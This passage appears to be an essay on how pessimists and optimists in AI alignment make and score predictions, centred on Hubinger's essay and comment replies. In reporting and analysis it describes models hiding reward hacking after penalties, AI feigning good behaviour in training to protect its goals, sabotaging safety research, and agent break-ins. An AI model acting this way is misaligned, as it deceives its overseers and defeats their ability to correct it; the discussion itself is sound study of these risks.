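Pessimists deserve more credit for predictions their rivals didn't share. In Yudkowsky's story about smiles, the AI first proposes to inject people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then plans to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, and behaves reassuringly so that nobody will edit its goal. Google's accident with Gemini resembled part of this, because a penalty for shortcuts made the model stop mentioning them while it kept taking them. But Google's result doesn't show that the model was protecting a goal. Yudkowsky also didn't specify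 a date or a kind of training that would have let anyone check the story.

Christiano's record is more useful because he said where he had been wrong. In 2018 and 2019, he expected RL to account for most of the computing power used to train advanced AI, but language models then succeeded with very little RL. In 2023 he admitted the mistake and became more hopeful about alignment, but he added that RL might well become more important later and bring the old risks with it. This happened within two years. His forecast was better than a general warning that AI would cheat, because he named the change in training that would cause trouble. Marks was similarly specific when he warned about models tampering with the measures their overseers rely on. Neither man's forecast depended on the belief that AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

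### When visible failures are the easy part

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, explains why someone can be pleased with current models and still worried. He writes that if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, such as reward hacking and misconduct in agentic tests, then alignment is at the "trivial" or "steam engine" end of Olah's scale, and he expects them to succeed. In his view, the hard part begins when models do work that people can't check, or behave well only while people can still check their work.

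In early 2024 he had put numbers on three ways this could go wrong, and his essay returned to each of them.

| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, at a large enough scale | 5–10% | Cut to 1–5% |
| RL that accidentally brings out a bad character the model has learned from text | 10–15% | Developers have met only the easy version |
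| RL on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely encountered |

The third danger starts when training rewards an AI for seeking money and influence, which it needs to run a company well over several years. With enough of this training, it becomes an agent with lasting goals. If those goals differ from the developers', it has a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changes them. From then on, developers can't infer its goals from its good scores, and training no longer corrects those goals.

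Hubinger treated good news as evidence when he lowered the first estimate. He could also point out that he and his coauthors had argued in early 2023 that models that only predict text were unlikely to be dangerous in this way. Most of his worry had always been about the third danger, so the failures of 2025 barely affected it.

On Hubinger's view, reward hacking and its fixes are equally weak evidence about how hard alignment is. Suppose the probability that developers will see some reward hacking is 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.95 if it is hard, and the probability that they will then fix it is 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.85 if it is hard. An optimist who starts with odds of 4 to 1 that alignment is easy drops to about 3.8 to 1 after the failure and returns to about 4 to 1 after the fix. A pessimist who agrees with Hubinger therefore can't present a cheating coding agent as proof that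 alignment is very hard. The fixes that reassured Leike are also only weak evidence for an optimist who agrees with Hubinger.

The break-ins of 2026 are also awkward for Hubinger because they count against his confidence in the companies more than they support his fears about smarter models. He had written that failing at the easy part would be "particularly embarrassing" and that he did not expect it. The agents often wrote down what they were doing, so anyone who looked could easily have detected the misconduct, yet Anthropic took from January to August to notice its earliest case. One person who replied to his essay had already disputed his confidence in the companies, arguing that developers and governments would fail even at a steam-engine problem unless they took extinction more seriously.

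Hubinger also expects more capable models to hide their misalignment better, so fewer visible failures wouldn't be enough to reassure him. But he suggests that researchers deliberately build misaligned models and test whether they can detect the misalignment from the models' internal activity when their behavior looks normal. If such methods reliably caught these models and kept finding nothing in ordinary ones, a pessimist like him should become more hopeful.

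### Two replies to Hubinger

In a reply under the essay, Garriga-Alonso said that several predictions of the "classical doom model" had failed. AI had not passed through the range of human intelligence in three minutes, and he expected that to take 5 to 20 years. Even at roughly human level, AI did not always look like ruthless optimization. He thought this should lower everyone's confidence in the older theory, including the parts nobody can test yet.

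He is right about any pessimist whose argument relied on a sudden leap. But he named no one and quoted no forecast, and most accusations against optimists have the same weakness. Hubinger answered that his own worry did not need a leap, because a misaligned model could quietly sabotage safety research and shape its successor to share its goals even if it could not take over by itself. Hacker-Opus's simulated attacks have since made the evidence on ruthlessness more mixed.

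The other reply was much gloomier. Hubinger had written that he would probably pick Claude 3 Opus if he had to choose between what it and an average person would each want after ideal reflection. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the model had come "not more than one millionth" of the way to having values as good as a person's. Asked why, the commenter pointed to general arguments about alignment and to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and cited nothing that Claude had done. The commenter also said that nobody could verify a clever solution by testing it on AIs too weak to kill us.

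If tests on weak AIs can't show that an alignment solution will work on a superintelligence, then failures by weak AIs are little evidence that no solution will. Yudkowsky can still cite ChatGPT's flattery against the claim that it is easy to make AIs nice, but he can't count it as strong support for a theory about superintelligence.

### Saying in advance what will not count

Two other comments, from separate discussions, show how pessimists respond when alignment techniques succeed. The commenter who said that RLHF's progress had been "priced in" was puzzled that it had made anyone much more optimistic. Another participant asked whether the commenter had really seen no chance of RLHF failing by now. The commenter admitted giving it some chance and said they had recorded no estimates at the time. They also conceded that some theories of misalignment popular in 2022 had lost ground, and wondered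 about a habit of treating the surviving theory as the one they had held all along.

That was unusually candid, and it shows why "I expected this" is worth little without a record. Someone else in the discussion put the good news at about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds that alignment is easy. A person who had given that a 20 percent chance would move to 33 percent, a modest but real change.

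The other commenter wrote that their view of the hard parts of alignment will not change very much when developers have more or less solved some of the medium-hard parts, and that "you can't accuse me of goalpost moving". The commenter's reason was that a method can completely solve the easy half of a problem without touching the hard half.

The commenter was honest to draw the line beforehand, and nobody can later call it an excuse. To be consistent, the commenter must also accept that failure on the medium-hard parts would hardly count. But announcing that evidence won't matter doesn't make the belief better supported. The belief then rests on an argument about the hard parts, and people should judge it by that argument.

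Evidence short of a catastrophe could count against the declaration, so it is not immune to evidence. The commenter also argued that developers mostly have to solve the hard parts before AI can drive progress in alignment research, but acknowledged that they might be wrong about what the hard parts are. Leike and Pachocki both plan to hand much of that research to AI. If their plan works while the hard parts are still unsolved, the commenter will have been wrong.

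A few pessimists have said more directly what would impress them. One reader who sided with MIRI against Barnett said he would change his mind if developers could make models that nobody can jailbreak, without relying on filters. Soares said, in an answer Bensinger passed on, that he would be relatively impressed if researchers understood models well enough to predict precisely the abilities and quirks of the next generation before running it. His standard is very demanding, but it is public, and researchers could meet it without first building a superintelligence.
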